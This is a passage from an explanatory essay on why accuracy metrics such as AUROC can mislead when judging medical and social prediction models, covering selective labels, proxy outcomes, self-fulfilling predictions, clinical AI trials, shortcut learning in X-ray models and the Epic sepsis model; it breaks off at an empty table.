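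Researchers have often counted all deaths after doctors stopped treatment as failures to recover. A model trained on those labels largely learns to predict when doctors will stop treatment, and doctors who rely on it may bring about the deaths it predicts. Shen and colleagues instead used expert estimates from an earlier study. Three to five experts had read a summary of each uncertain case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and surviving to discharge if treatment had continued. They chose from seven ranges, and most of their answers were 1% or lower.

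Shen and colleagues then trained neural networks that gave different weights to the expert estimates and to known poor outcomes. The table compares three of them. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

| Training | AUROC, known cases | Brier score, known cases | Average gap from expert estimates, uncertain cases |
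|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate weight on expert estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Heavy weight on expert estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

A hospital that compared these models by AUROC would find them practically identical. Yet for patients with uncertain outcomes, the first model's estimates of the chance of recovery differed from the experts' by 41 percentage points on average. It had learned from patients with known outcomes, who were much healthier. About 28% of them had been in the deepest category of coma, compared with 67% of those with uncertain outcomes.

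The remedy makes predictions much less accurate for patients with known outcomes. Giving each of these patients a 68% chance of recovery, the group's average, would earn a Brier score of 0.218. Both models trained on expert estimates scored worse because they put recovery chances too low for patients who did recover. Agreement with the experts doesn't prove accuracy either, since the experts may share the pessimism of the doctors who withdrew treatment. Shen and colleagues leave the balance between the two groups to practitioners and don't claim to have found the true recovery probabilities.

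### Retraining on accepted cases

Missing outcomes can do more damage when a model's decisions determine what data its next version learns from. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) used a small example to prove that a model retrained only on accepted cases can end up arbitrarily far from the one that complete data would produce.

Suppose 90% of loan applicants are of type A and 10% of type B, and all of them would repay. The bank's model has one adjustable number, θ, which ranges from 0 to some maximum. Raising θ raises the predicted chance that type B will repay and lowers it for type A. If the bank could see every outcome, the best value would be 0, which treats the types alike. But a bank that starts with any θ above 0 rejects all type A applicants, so it sees outcomes only for type B, all of whom repay. Retraining on those data moves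 θ to its maximum, however large, because that value fits them best. The bank's records then contain no bad loans, although it is rejecting 90% of the applicants who would repay.

This is a worst case, and the model is too simple to give both types a high chance of repaying. The usual error may be much smaller. Valdrighi and colleagues also offer a remedy that uses what the bank knows about rejected applicants. It sets upper and lower limits on each one's chance of repaying, based on similar applicants whom the bank accepted, and trains the model against the worst case within those limits. In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, this method came closer than competing methods to the model trained on every outcome.

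The limits depend on how much the chance of repayment can differ between similar applicants. A bank with a fixed cutoff cannot learn this from accepted cases alone. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore assumed a value in their main experiments and, in another, estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random. A bank may be able to afford a few such loans, but a hospital could not ethically choose at random which patients to keep on life support.

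### Measuring the wrong outcome

Sometimes an outcome is recorded for everyone but only approximates the one that matters. Medical records contain no direct measure of how much care a person needs, so the developers of an American algorithm that selected patients for extra help trained it to predict health costs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that the algorithm systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients. The health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients because of unequal access to care. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

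Testing the model against later costs could not have exposed the problem, because the model could predict costs perfectly and still misjudge need. Random errors in a proxy, or stand-in outcome, would matter less because they tend to cancel out over many patients. But the errors often follow a pattern. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* cites evidence that arrests differ from actual offending in a non-random way. The consensus recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* therefore call on those who document a dataset to highlight proxies and other labels at high risk of bias.

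Such bias is hard to detect. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that if one group has worse recorded outcomes, it is impossible to tell from the records alone whether the group is really worse off or the labels are biased. Comparing several proxies can sometimes help. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, were able to compare predicted costs with patients' chronic illnesses.

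### Coston's falsification test

The earlier test of predicted admissions success compares outcomes in this way. *Falsifying Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) adapts the test from placebo tests, in which researchers look for an effect where there should be none. In 1799, the physician John Haygarth tested metal rods that their seller claimed could draw out disease. He treated patients with wooden copies, and they reported similar relief, so the metal could not be the cause. Social scientists use negative controls in the same way. If employment seems to respond to a minimum wage increase before it takes effect, something else is probably responsible.

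Coston's test requires the tester to name one or more permissible outcomes, which are reasonable proxies for what the model should predict, and an impermissible outcome, which the model should not be predicting. For a tool meant to diagnose depression, anxiety could be the impermissible outcome. Many depressed people are also anxious, so even a good tool will predict anxiety to some extent, but it should predict depression better.

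The tester first uses a separate set of cases to convert the model's score into a calibrated probability for each outcome. On new cases, the tester then calculates the loss for each outcome, a penalty that grows as the probability moves away from what happened. With one permissible outcome, the quantity of interest for each case is:

difference = loss on the impermissible outcome − loss on the permissible outcome

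The null hypothesis is that the average difference is zero or less, meaning that the model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well. The model passes only if the test rejects this hypothesis. At the usual 5% level, a model for which the hypothesis is true has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

When there are several permissible outcomes, the tester ranks the losses within each case, giving rank 1 to the best-predicted outcome. If the model predicted three permissible outcomes and the impermissible one equally well, the impermissible one would have an average rank of 2.5. The model passes if the impermissible outcome's average rank is significantly higher than that. This is a looser standard, because a model would pass if the impermissible outcome always ranked third of four, even though the model predicted it better than one of the permissible outcomes.

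Coston built an admissions model that used law school applicants' test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of people and the best-predicted for 2.4%. It did not pass for race, which was the best-predicted for 91%. To check the test itself, Coston treated final grades as impermissible and first-year grades as permissible. The model did not pass, which is the right result because both measure academic success.

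Comparing losses can mislead when some outcomes are much rarer than others. Because 93% of people in these data are white, a model with no information about race could give everyone a 93% chance of being white and have an average loss of only 0.25 on the logarithmic scale that Coston uses. For an outcome that splits people evenly, such as grades above the median, a model with no information would have an average loss of 0.69. This effect apparently explains why the model did not pass the comparison for family income, where only 8% of people were in the high-income group, even though its AUROC was lower for high income (0.54) than for final grades (0.65). The concern about race does not depend on this effect, since the AUROC was 0.89 for race and at most 0.76 for any permissible outcome.

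A useless model can also pass the test when most people have the same outcome. If 93% of people passed the bar exam and half were women, a model that gave everyone the same score would have a loss of 0.25 on the exam and 0.69 on gender. It would pass the test with the exam as the permissible outcome, even though it could not distinguish between applicants.

Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The permissible outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible one was being under 25. The AUROC was 0.70 for re-arrest and 0.69 for age, and COMPAS did not pass. The data therefore don't establish whether the score does more than pick out young defendants. With race as the impermissible outcome, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the limit of 0.025 set by a correction for running two tests.

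Passing the test would not have shown that COMPAS predicts crime. Police arrest members of some groups more often than others for the same conduct, so a model can predict re-arrest well and still be wrong about who offends. The health-cost model might have passed too, with cost as the permissible outcome and race as the impermissible one, because its flaw was using cost to measure need. The test also covers only the impermissible outcomes that the tester thought to name. Coston adds that passing does not make a model fair or ready for use, and that developers whose model fails should reconsider the prediction task instead of adjusting the model until it passes. The COMPAS data also have selective labels, because they leave out defendants who stayed in jail and had no opportunity to reoffend.

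## Predictions that change the outcomes they are scored on

When a judge jails a defendant, the court never learns whether the defendant would have appeared. In a hospital the outcome is usually visible, but the forecast may already have changed it. Suppose the sepsis model predicts a 40% risk for 100 patients and a 10% risk for another 100. If doctors never see the forecasts, 40 patients in the first group and 10 in the second develop sepsis, so the model is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.70. If doctors do see the forecasts, and early treatment halves the risk in the first group, 20 patients in that group and 10 in the second develop sepsis. The 40% forecast is now twice the observed rate, and the AUROC has fallen to 0.60. Anyone monitoring accuracy would conclude that the model had deteriorated, although it had helped to prevent 20 cases.

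Feedback can also make a model look right, as when a comatose patient dies because a pessimistic forecast led doctors to withdraw life support. Milder versions occur in ordinary care, such as when doctors use prognostic scores to avoid over-treating small cell lung cancer patients with a poor outlook because they assume treatment would be futile.

Researchers call this performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines as a situation in which making a prediction can change the reality it concerns. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the idea to mid-twentieth-century sociologists and philosophers. Ordinary validation measures a model's errors on data from before anyone used it, whereas work on performative prediction studies errors on the data that arise once people act on the model. The 2023 paper observes that a model can do well on such data either because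 it forecasts outcomes better or because its use pushes outcomes towards the forecasts.

### A harmful model with a rising AUROC

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the hospital to use it less. The hospital decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation than slow ones do.

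The table gives illustrative numbers for two groups of 100 patients each, assuming that radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, fast-growing | 40% | 20% |
| Six-month survival, slow-growing | 62% | 62% |
| Overall survival | 51% | 41% |
| AUROC | 0.61 | 0.72 |

For a model with only two possible forecasts, the AUROC is the average of the share of survivors whom the model rated as likely to survive and the share of non-survivors whom it rated as less likely to. Under the old policy, 62 of the 102 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 60 of the 98 patients who died had fast-growing ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.61. Under the new policy, the shares are 62 of 82 and 80 of 118, which gives 0.72. By this measure the model appears to have improved, although 20 more of the 200 patients have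 died.

If the hospital had stopped treating the slow-growing tumours instead, it would have halved its use of radiotherapy, while survival would have stayed at 51% and the AUROC at 0.61. The original forecasts were accurate, since patients with fast-growing tumours did die sooner. The hospital's mistake was to use a forecast of survival as if it measured how much treatment would help. Radiotherapy raised survival by 20 percentage points among patients with fast-growing tumours and not at all among the others. When the aim is to decide whom to treat, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend building models that estimate outcomes with and without treatment.

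### The theorem on self-fulfilling models

The radiotherapy case is an instance of a general result. van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a model that uses one yes-or-no feature to predict a yes-or-no outcome. They make three assumptions:

- Before the model, the hospital treated either everyone or no one.
- With the model, it treats only patients whose forecast is above a threshold, and this includes one group but not the other.
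- The mix of patients stays the same.

"When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies" defines a model as self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment, and as harmful if outcomes get worse for one of the two patient groups. It proves that some models are both, and that these are not just isolated exceptions. Deployment changes only one group's treatment, so only that group's outcomes can change. The AUROC rises if this change widens the gap between the groups in the direction the model predicted, which can happen when the worse-off group's outcomes get even worse. The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy before deployment, so even excellent results at several other hospitals would not guarantee that using the model helps patients.

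The next table shows what happens under these assumptions if the treatment helps whoever gets it. If it harms them instead, the entries in the last two columns reverse.

| Whom the hospital treats with the model | Whom it treated before | Effect of using the model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | No one | Beneficial | Falls |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Harmful | Falls |
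| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Beneficial | Rises |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harmful | Rises |

When a treatment is helpful, the change in AUROC depends on which patients the hospital treats, but the benefit or harm depends on whether the model led the hospital to add or withdraw treatment. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC could therefore keep a harmful model or discard a good one. If the hospital also knows its earlier treatment policy, it can infer from the change in AUROC whether the model did harm, provided nothing else has changed. The AUROC can also fall because the model generalizes poorly to new patients.

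van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations with a range of plausible treatment effects. Harmful models with a rising AUROC turned up in ordinary conditions, even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups, and the AUROC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. But few real hospitals have treated everyone or no one, and most models use many features. The researchers leave those cases to future work, so the theorem proves that the danger exists without showing how common it is.

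### Why a useful model loses its calibration

A calibration check would have noticed something in the radiotherapy case, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. A second theorem explains what such a check can and cannot reveal. For each group of patients:

change in outcome rate = change in treatment rate × effect of treatment

If the model was calibrated on the old data and is still calibrated after deployment, the outcome rate cannot have changed in any group, so one of the two terms on the right must be zero for each group. Either the group gets the same treatment as before, or the treatment does not change its outcome rate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. It could still be useful for other purposes, such as helping patients to plan.

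A model should become miscalibrated if its use makes treatment either better or worse. Survival below the forecast suggests that the model did harm, but survival could also have fallen because the hospital changed something else at the same time, or because of a longer trend.

If the hospital retrained its model on the new data, even this clue would disappear, because the model would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours and 62% for slow ones, exactly matching what happens under the harmful policy. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that one can always find predictions that influence outcomes and remain calibrated. Some of these predictions match the observed frequencies perfectly but explain none of the variation in outcomes.

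### What a randomised trial tests

A randomised trial tests the benefit claim directly, which a validation study cannot do. It compares patients whose doctors have the model with similar patients whose doctors don't. In the radiotherapy case, a trial with about 390 patients in each arm would have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in survival from 51% to 41%, without anyone needing to calculate an AUROC.

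The trial also covers everything that happens between the forecast and the outcome, such as an alert arriving too late or a ward having no free beds. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a randomised pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool that suggested programmes for jobseekers. Accuracy is an unreliable guide even for choosing between models. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) shows that the model with the best AUROC or the smallest squared error is not always the one that does the most good.

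Before a trial, a hospital can run the model silently, storing its forecasts from live patient records without showing them to anyone who treats the patients. The forecasts then cannot change the outcomes, so the hospital can measure the model's accuracy under its present care. It can also check whether the data reach the model in time. But the outcomes still reflect the treatment doctors already give, which is how one model came to rate asthma as protective against death from pneumonia. Silent running also cannot test whether doctors would make better decisions with the forecasts. During a trial, the hospital can keep running the model silently for the control group, where its accuracy remains measurable even if use of the forecasts prevents events in the other group.

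Most trials of such models randomise doctors, wards or hospitals instead of individual patients, a design called cluster randomisation. A doctor who sees the model's advice for one patient may remember it when treating the next, which would blur the comparison. The disadvantage is that patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information. The required number of patients grows by a factor of

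1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. If each doctor in the radiotherapy trial treated 20 patients and ρ were 5%, the trial would need about 1,500 patients instead of 780.

Hospitals that want everyone to have the model eventually can use a stepped-wedge design, in which all clusters start without the model and adopt it in random order. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for such a trial at several hospitals.

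*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, an earlier study, followed 2,906 patients who triggered an alert. The cardiac arrest rate was 1.06% among the 1,409 patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours, and 2.07% among the rest. But the study was not randomised. Staff chose whom to reassess, and they may have passed over patients who were too ill to benefit. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had responded, could also end up in the comparison group, which would make responding look more effective than it was. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences between the groups, but this cannot remove unrecorded ones.

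### Recent trials of opaque medical models

The most striking positive result comes from CONCERN, an early warning system for hospital patients. It uses machine learning to analyse nurses' record-keeping, because nurses check on patients and record more often when they are worried about them. NEJM Journal Watch reports that investigators randomised 74 hospital units in two American health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it, or one fewer death per 250 patients. Liu, summarising the trial for JournalFeed, reports that the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%).

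The same trial found a 25% higher rate of unanticipated transfers to intensive care. The protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed these transfers among the negative outcomes that the system was meant to reduce. The extra transfers may be part of how the system saved lives, if staff moved patients to intensive care before it was too late. If transfers count as deterioration when the deployed model is scored, an alert that prompts a transfer makes its own prediction come true. The score could also affect the model's inputs, because a nurse who sees a high score may check the patient more often, and the extra notes could raise the score further.

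A model that ranks patients accurately by risk may still have little effect on their care. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a cluster-randomised trial of a sepsis alert at a Thai hospital, which included 574 patients with sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.93, far better than that of the standard checklists. The share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time from triage to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. Time to antibiotics is also an intermediate measure, and the outcome that matters is whether the patient survives.

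A trial in Kenya found no significant benefit from AI Consult, a language-model tool that reads clinicians' notes during a visit and warns of possible errors. In the trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. An expert panel judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not.

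After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the two arms drew on the clinics unevenly, with one clinic supplying 329 patients to the group with the tool and 24 to the other. By Mayo's standard, this was not a severe test of the claim that the tool has no benefit, since a trial with so few failures could easily miss a moderate benefit. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

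Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* cites an earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits in which AI Consult reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. In the trial, too, clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, and reviewers were more likely to find their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. These improvements did not clearly change how patients fared. Most patients recover from the illnesses that clinics see, which leaves little room for improvement. Clinicians also often disregarded the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 92% of the outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians had fully followed only 19.5%.

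### Trials or explanations

Some researchers conclude that regulators should ask for trials and worry less about whether anyone can explain a model. Mayo quotes two versions of this argument from 2021 in *The AI/ML Wars*. Babic and colleagues, in *Science*, call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" because a separate method generates them and they may not give the model's actual reasons. They want regulators to examine how a system performs in the hands of its intended users, using well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. Ghassemi and colleagues compare AI with acetaminophen (paracetamol), which many randomised trials have shown to be safe and effective, although scientists still disagree about how it works.

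Defenders of black-box models also cite the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and the action of lithium, a mood stabiliser, is still uncertain. Plausible explanations, by contrast, have led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make recurrence less likely, until clinical trials showed that it did not. If medicine accepts treatments that work for unknown reasons, defenders argue, it should accept models on the same terms. Insisting on simpler models could lead to more deaths if those models miss more disease.

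This argument supports trials of decisions. People often recommend these together with tests of a model's outputs, but the two are different. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) argues that being able to run a black-box model at will is necessary and sufficient for trusting it, and that being able to interpret it is neither. *Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) argues that regulators should rely mainly on validation, meaning checks that outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. The radiotherapy model could pass such checks. Someone could run it as often as they liked and find that it always gave the correct survival rate for patients under the old policy. They would discover the harm only by studying what doctors did with the forecasts.

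Trials also have serious limits, the first of which is that they can miss rare harms. Reviewers in the Kenyan trial attributed no serious adverse event to the tool among 4,693 patients. By the zero-failure bound, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 4,693, or about 640 serious harms per million patients, and higher if harms cluster by clinician. CONCERN's trial was more than six times as large, but no feasible trial could detect a fatal error that occurs once in a million cases.

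A trial also evaluates one version of a tool in one place. Michigan Public (2026) notes that the tool in the Kenyan trial ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that OpenAI had released newer models by the time the results appeared. Replacing the model might improve the advice or introduce errors that clinicians have not learned to recognise. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* adds that researchers still need to evaluate the tool in richer countries, where care is already good. Changing the threshold for an alert can matter as much as changing the model. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulated more accurate versions of a bail risk score by correcting some of its wrong predictions, and also varied the decision threshold. Both changes altered the estimated effect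 of giving people the score.

Some trials are impossible, such as one that would decide whether to continue a comatose patient's life support. For a model that warns of a rare disaster, there may never be enough cases for a comparison. Even a successful trial doesn't test the claim about why the model works. If CONCERN works because nurses at two health systems record more when they are worried, it could fail at a hospital where nurses record on a fixed schedule. The trial measured the benefit under existing habits, and a reader who knows what the model relies on can see which changes in those habits would threaten it. Acetaminophen's chemistry, by contrast, stays the same when a hospital changes its software or paperwork.

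Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, also rejects post-hoc explanations but would replace black boxes with readable models wherever the stakes are high. Mayo declines to take a side. She agrees with the call for trials where they are feasible, but notes that their use is highly restricted, and she doubts that being readable makes a model well tested. The Duke chemotherapy model, for example, was badly validated but was not a black box in the usual sense. An explanation that reveals no bias also doesn't count in a model's favour if the method had no chance of finding any.

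Mayo therefore asks both camps for techniques that severely probe "the black and white boxes", including the assumptions behind them, and that let people contest a decision. Probing a trial this way means asking which harms it would probably have detected. Probing an explanation means finding out how often the method would have given the same account of a model that works differently. Mayo quotes the philosopher David Watson's complaint that explanation methods come without estimates of their expected error rates, which makes it impossible to test them severely, though Watson hopes to remedy this.

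### What medical-device regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before companies can sell them, and some predictive software counts as a device. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance for devices that use AI. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, reports that the draft recommends managing safety and effectiveness throughout a product's life, from development to use. The FDA lists a final version among its planned guidance but has not yet published it.

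The FDA has settled more of its policy on later changes to a model. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a company describe in advance how it intends to modify a model. The plan should state what will change, how the company will develop, validate and introduce each change, and what effects the changes could have. If the FDA accepts the plan when it reviews the device, the company can make those changes without a new submission each time. This partly answers the objection that a trial covers only one version, because the company has to say beforehand how it will test the next one. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable.

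Generative AI, including language models, raises harder questions because one device can produce an enormous variety of outputs. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to assess such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the proposed approach ranks devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber, which represents businesses, supports the approach and wants the FDA to use it to decide how much evidence each device needs. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel note that Europe's AI Act requires testing and validation of high-risk systems.

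van Amsterdam and colleagues object that the monitoring envisaged by American and European regulators seems to centre on predictive performance. They were writing before the FDA's 2025 guidance, but their objection applies to any change plan that judges updates by accuracy alone. Suppose the radiotherapy hospital had such a plan and retrained its model every year. The first update would pass easily, with perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.72, and patients with fast-growing tumours would continue to go untreated. To catch the harm, the plan would have to compare their survival with that of similar patients whose doctors do not use the model.

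## Models that score well for the wrong reasons

The radiotherapy model forecast survival from tumour growth, which does affect survival. Other models are accurate because they use a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but isn't what the models' makers want them to detect. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, so it was strong evidence of cancer in the records, but it will be missing when a doctor wants the network's help in making that judgement.

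### Models that tie on the test set

Training on those photographs favours the shortcut, because a network that ignored the ink would have scored worse on them. In other cases, the data favour neither the shortcut nor the right feature. Many models then fit the test data equally well but behave differently elsewhere, which D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification.

Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. While almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, and only this difference can be estimated from early case counts. If the rate is 0.2 a day, an infectious period of 1 day with β = 1.2 fits the counts perfectly, and so does a period of 20 days with β = 0.25. The epidemic peaks with about 1.5% of the population infected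 in the first case and about 48% in the second. More early case counts would make the estimate of 0.2 more precise but would not help to choose between the two forecasts.

A neural network has far more unknowns, and its training usually starts from random values. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same networks repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which determines those values and other chance elements of training. Fifty copies of an image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated images. Even on the standard test, two copies gave different answers for 16% of images on average, although they made almost the same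 number of errors.

The same thing happened with networks that detect diabetic eye disease. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera that supplied the training images, but clearly different calibration on a fifth type. A clinic with the fifth type could not have used the standard test to choose between them.

Underspecification can also affect models simple enough to write down. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear formulas that predicted pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Each formula used a different selection from the same clusters of variants that nearly always occur together. All 1,000 did about equally well on British people, but their accuracy varied much more on people of other backgrounds. The rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135.

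More test data of the same kind cannot tell such models apart. Suppose one version of the sepsis model relies on signs of infection and another on the blood culture order, and they disagree only about patients who have one without the other. If 1 patient in 1,000 fits this description, the two versions' true accuracy can differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. A larger test set would measure that difference more precisely but would not increase it. At a hospital that orders cultures routinely, 20% of patients might have an order without signs of infection, and accuracy could differ by up to 20 points.

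Testers therefore need cases on which the candidate models disagree. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stating the required behaviour as a "contract" that a stress test can falsify. The test might compare the model's performance across subgroups of patients, use data from a new setting, or change one feature of a case and rerun the model. In their language experiments, scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated, so passing one test gave little reason to expect a model to pass another. A result applies only to the version tested. A hospital that retrains its model every year would have to repeat the stress tests each time, because the new version could rely on a different shortcut and still get the same score on the standard test.

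### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

External validation tests a model on data from sites that provided none of its training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sites, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

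Much of the higher figure required no medical knowledge. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. If an X-ray showing pneumonia is paired with one that doesn't, nearly three-quarters of the time the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore gives an AUROC of 0.861. Within the individual hospitals, the network scored only 0.805 and 0.733. Another network correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side.

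To test whether networks exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues drew training data from groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
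| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the network's score rose on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and fell on those from Indiana, the new hospital. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but chance cannot easily explain the gap between the two columns in the lower rows. But networks trained on Mount Sinai or NIH alone did about as well in Indiana as at the hospital they were trained on, although 39 cases might be too few to reveal a moderate drop.

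*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined a more extreme case. Early in the pandemic, many developers took all their X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and all their other X-rays from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering, then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" and says that the usual corrections fail when the association is perfect, according to the Allen School (2021), the researchers' computer science school at the University of Washington.

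The researchers recreated this approach with 408 COVID-19 X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 X-rays from NIH. The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler models had the same problem, so the size of the networks did not cause it. The gap remained when the researchers counted only X-rays in which a radiologist had noted evidence of the disease, so it was not explained by Spanish patients who had COVID-19 without visible signs in their lungs. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the American set, even though the Spanish images all came from one region and seemed less likely to contain shortcuts. DeGrave thinks hospitals rarely or never used such models to treat patients.

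External validation exposed these failures, but it can miss a shortcut that works at every hospital tested. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A network that detected the tube could pass validation at many hospitals and then miss newly arrived patients who didn't have one yet. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients with and without COVID-19 were positioned differently in both the American and Spanish collections, so some of the performance that remained in external validation may also have come from shortcuts.

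Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before anyone relies on a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check for a particular shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a network can distinguish positive from negative cases, the data contains the shortcut it checks for. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. It cannot rule out shortcuts that none of the networks check for.

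### The Epic sepsis model

A model can score well on medical records by picking up on doctors' own suspicions. Doctors order tests and drugs when they suspect an illness, so a model that uses those orders as inputs may only tell them what they already think. This is a form of label leakage, in which a model's inputs reveal the outcome it is supposed to predict.

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American medical records company, released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. It calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 20 minutes. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. Anyone with the inputs and weights could see how much an antibiotic order raises the score, so the model is a black box only because Epic keeps its proprietary formula secret.

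Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model at the University of Michigan in 2021 and found an AUROC of 0.63 for scores before the onset of sepsis. They also noticed that the score often reached the alert threshold only after staff had given antibiotics or measured lactate, a blood test used in diagnosing sepsis. This suggested that when doctors suspect sepsis, their orders enter the record and raise the score. If so, the model should be less accurate when tested only on scores calculated before the first of these orders.

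Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this with stored scores from 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the highest score before a given cutoff. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign of treatment.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
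|---|---|---|---|
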